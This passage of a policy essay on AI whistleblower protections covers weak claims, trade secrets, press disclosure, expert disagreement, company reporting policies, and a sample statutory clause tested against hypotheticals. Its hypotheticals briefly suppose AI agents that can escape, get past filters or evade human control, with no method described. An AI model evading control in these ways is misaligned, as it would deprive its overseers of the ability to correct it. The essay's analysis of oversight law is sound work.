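Lawyers who advise employers take the risk of weak claims seriously. Mondaq's article on New York's portal tells companies to expect that internal concerns, "whether well-founded or not", may reach the Attorney General. Its article on SB 53 warns that "civil litigation under the act can also be costly" because of the company's burden of proof. Transformer reports that the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups publicly opposed SB 53, but no individual AI company did. Anthropic supported the bill. It had also backed SB 1047, the earlier California bill, while criticising that bill's whistleblower provisions.

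GAO found that weak reports can be a burden. The SEC received more than 14,000 tips from two people in fiscal year 2024. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received hundreds of purely speculative claims in a year, and its whistleblower office said these claims cost far more to handle than they were worth.

But both agencies deal with breaches of law and pay rewards. Their experience suggests that money attracts weak reports even where the subject is narrow. The SEC responded by barring people who repeatedly claim rewards for unrelated tips and by adding tests that block automated submissions. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that S. 1792 offers no rewards. An AI agency would therefore probably attract fewer weak reports.

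Anyone can send a tip, but only a worker who has suffered some harm can claim retaliation. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws. According to GAO, 4,773 of these complaints ended well for the worker from fiscal year 2018 to 2023. OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated in only 203 of them, about 4 per cent, and the rest ended in settlements.

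Those figures could support either side. Employers may have settled because the claims were strong, or because settling weak ones was cheaper than fighting them. GAO doesn't give the total number of complaints or separate broad laws from narrow ones, so its figures can't show whether a danger standard would produce more weak claims.

Supporters of whistleblower laws cite figures that have a similar limit. Ganz and Koch cite a law review article for the claim that whistleblowers uncover 40 per cent of fraud, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. Luskin writes that whistleblowers' tips led to about 70 per cent of the money the Justice Department recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. Both are good evidence that insiders know things investigators don't. But fraud is illegal, and federal fraud law pays large rewards, so the figures are of little use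 for judging warnings about dangers that break no law.

### Trade secrets and dangerous information

The Institute for Law & AI explains that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a competitor's employee and obtain the competitor's trade secrets, such as model weights or training methods, under the pretence of whistleblowing. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

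Limits on who may receive a report can address most of this. The Institute suggests that legislators could protect only reports to a secure government office. That would be a mistake if it excluded reports to managers, because most employees tell a manager first and could lose their jobs before they contacted the government.

Wilson and colleagues add that an employee may not need to reveal a secret, because the finding that a model failed a safety test is often less sensitive than the method behind the test. They also cite federal safety rules for hazardous chemicals, which already require companies to share trade secrets with people who investigate accidents or audit compliance, but let companies ask them to sign confidentiality agreements.

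The federal trade-secret immunity doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no law, and states can't change that. Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend the immunity to warnings about significant risks to public welfare. Without that change, a state law that protects warnings about danger may protect an engineer's job but not shield her from trade-secret liability for the test logs she attaches to her report.

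### Whether the press should be different

Ganz and Koch recommend against protecting disclosure to the public in the United States. They acknowledge that international practice protects it when a danger is urgent or a company keeps ignoring the problem, but call this "unprecedented in the US". That is too strong, because federal employees can already go to newspapers, as Teresa Chambers did. Gitau and colleagues, writing for the same two organisations in the same month, recommend limited protection for public disclosure.

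The case for some protection is strongest when officials have failed to act. Transformer's reporter, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the media. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a structured channel.

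The law should define the danger the same way for every recipient. If it used one definition for regulators and a stricter one for newspapers, an employee would have to judge the same facts twice. It is simpler to vary the conditions for disclosure by recipient, as the EU directive does. The law could also refuse to protect disclosures of technical details that would help an attacker. The engineer in A would then be protected if she told a newspaper that an agent can escape and that officials have ignored her, but not if she described the route it would use.

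### When experts disagree

A court that hears a retaliation claim has to decide whether the employee's belief was acceptable, not whether a model is dangerous. Small differences in wording matter to that decision.

The Institute for Law & AI's proposal requires only a sincere belief. Ganz and Koch ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise *would* believe the same. If nine out of ten qualified researchers think a model is safe, the tenth could fail that test despite having good evidence. A better test is whether a competent person with the same information *could* believe it, which would protect a serious minority view but not an unfounded fear.

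An employer might reply that almost any claim about AI safety has some expert who believes it. This is partly true of general forecasts but less true of claims about a particular system. A researcher who says that an agent can get past a filter should have logs or test results, which a court can examine even if experts disagree about what they mean for humanity.

The decision about what to do with the model should be separate from the decision to protect the employee who raised the concern. The Institute describes AI whistleblower laws as "essentially an information-gathering authority", and on that view a regulator can investigate a warning and decide to do nothing, while the employee keeps her job. Regulators need staff who can investigate these warnings. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency that receives AI reports have ready access to technical experts, acknowledge reports by a deadline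 and publish anonymised figures on what happened to them.

### What company policies can do

A company could solve part of the problem without a new law by promising not to punish anyone who reports a danger. The promise could take effect immediately and cover contractors and staff in every country.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The publication Transformer found the policy general, with few specific guarantees, and noted that reports go to the company's legal team, which would also defend the company against a claim. Specialists told GAO that a lack of independence discourages people from using a reporting channel, so the legal team's dual role is a serious weakness. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. Alphabet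 and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about their policies.

Karl Koch, whose organisation campaigns for companies to publish these policies, also wants them to publish how often staff use the channels and how each case ends. OpenAI had not agreed to do that. Koch said another AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

Good company policies probably help, since a manager who hears about a fault early can fix it without a regulator or a lawsuit. But they are weakest when an employee most needs protection, because the company writes the policy and can usually change it. The company also decides whether the policy has been broken, unless she can persuade a court to treat it as a contract. A policy can't provide a government investigation or shift the burden of proof. Some agencies can't protect her either. According to GAO,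 the FTC accepts reports from the public but has no power to protect the people who make them from retaliation.

### A sample clause

A short clause could combine the general danger standard with AI examples:

> 1. An employer must not retaliate against a worker for reporting information that she reasonably believes shows:
>
>    (a) a substantial and specific danger to the public from the development, testing, storage or use of an AI system, whether or not anyone has broken a law; or
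>
>    (b) a breach of a law on AI safety, or a serious failure to keep a public commitment about the safety of an AI system.
>
> 2. Dangers to the public include an AI system's ability to enter computers without permission, evade human control, help someone carry out an attack, or seriously harm the physical or mental health of its users. Other dangers also count.
>
> 3. To decide whether a danger is substantial and specific, a court must consider its severity together with its probability.
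>
> 4. A belief is reasonable if a competent person with the same information could hold it, even if other experts disagree.

Other sections of the law would have to name the permitted recipients, override confidentiality agreements and define "worker". The Institute for Law & AI wants that definition to include outside evaluators, as do Ganz and Koch, who also want express protection for duty speech (reports made as part of a worker's job). The clause should add to existing laws, not replace them.

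In A, the clause protects the engineer if she has concrete evidence, such as logs that show the open route. Unlike New York's law, the clause defines entering computers without permission as a danger to the public in its first example, so she doesn't have to prove that the agent threatens anyone's health. She still has to show that the danger is substantial, and an agent that could open only one harmless test server might not qualify. Her first email to her manager counts, since she doesn't have to show that the company responded badly.

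B falls under paragraph 1(b), so the employee doesn't need to know what the skipped tests would have found. Wilson and colleagues want the law to cover broken public commitments. Luskin would also include breaches of a company's internal safety protocols, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. The clause uses public commitments because internal protocols can be trivial and change weekly. The clause could still encourage companies to promise less, as Bullock and Arnold warned about an earlier proposal. But a company would gain less by promising nothing, because paragraph 1(a) would still apply to it. The word "serious" excludes a minor test that ran a week late, unless the delay broke a law.

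The last example in C makes clear that a product's users are part of the public. An employee should qualify if she knows of several teenagers whose illness a chatbot has made worse. If she knows of only one, she would need some reason to think the chatbot caused the harm and could do the same to others.

The clause would also help the researcher who sees a 2 per cent chance of mass casualties, because paragraph 3 lets severity make up for low probability. Employers will worry that anyone could then qualify by alleging a tiny chance of a billion deaths. The requirement of a specific danger should exclude most such claims, but judges would have to decide how small a probability is too small. A forecast about a model that the company may train in three years would probably still not qualify.

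D fails because a cut in one researcher's bonus is neither a danger to the public nor a breach of a law on AI safety. The clause therefore doesn't need Ireland's exclusion for personal grievances.
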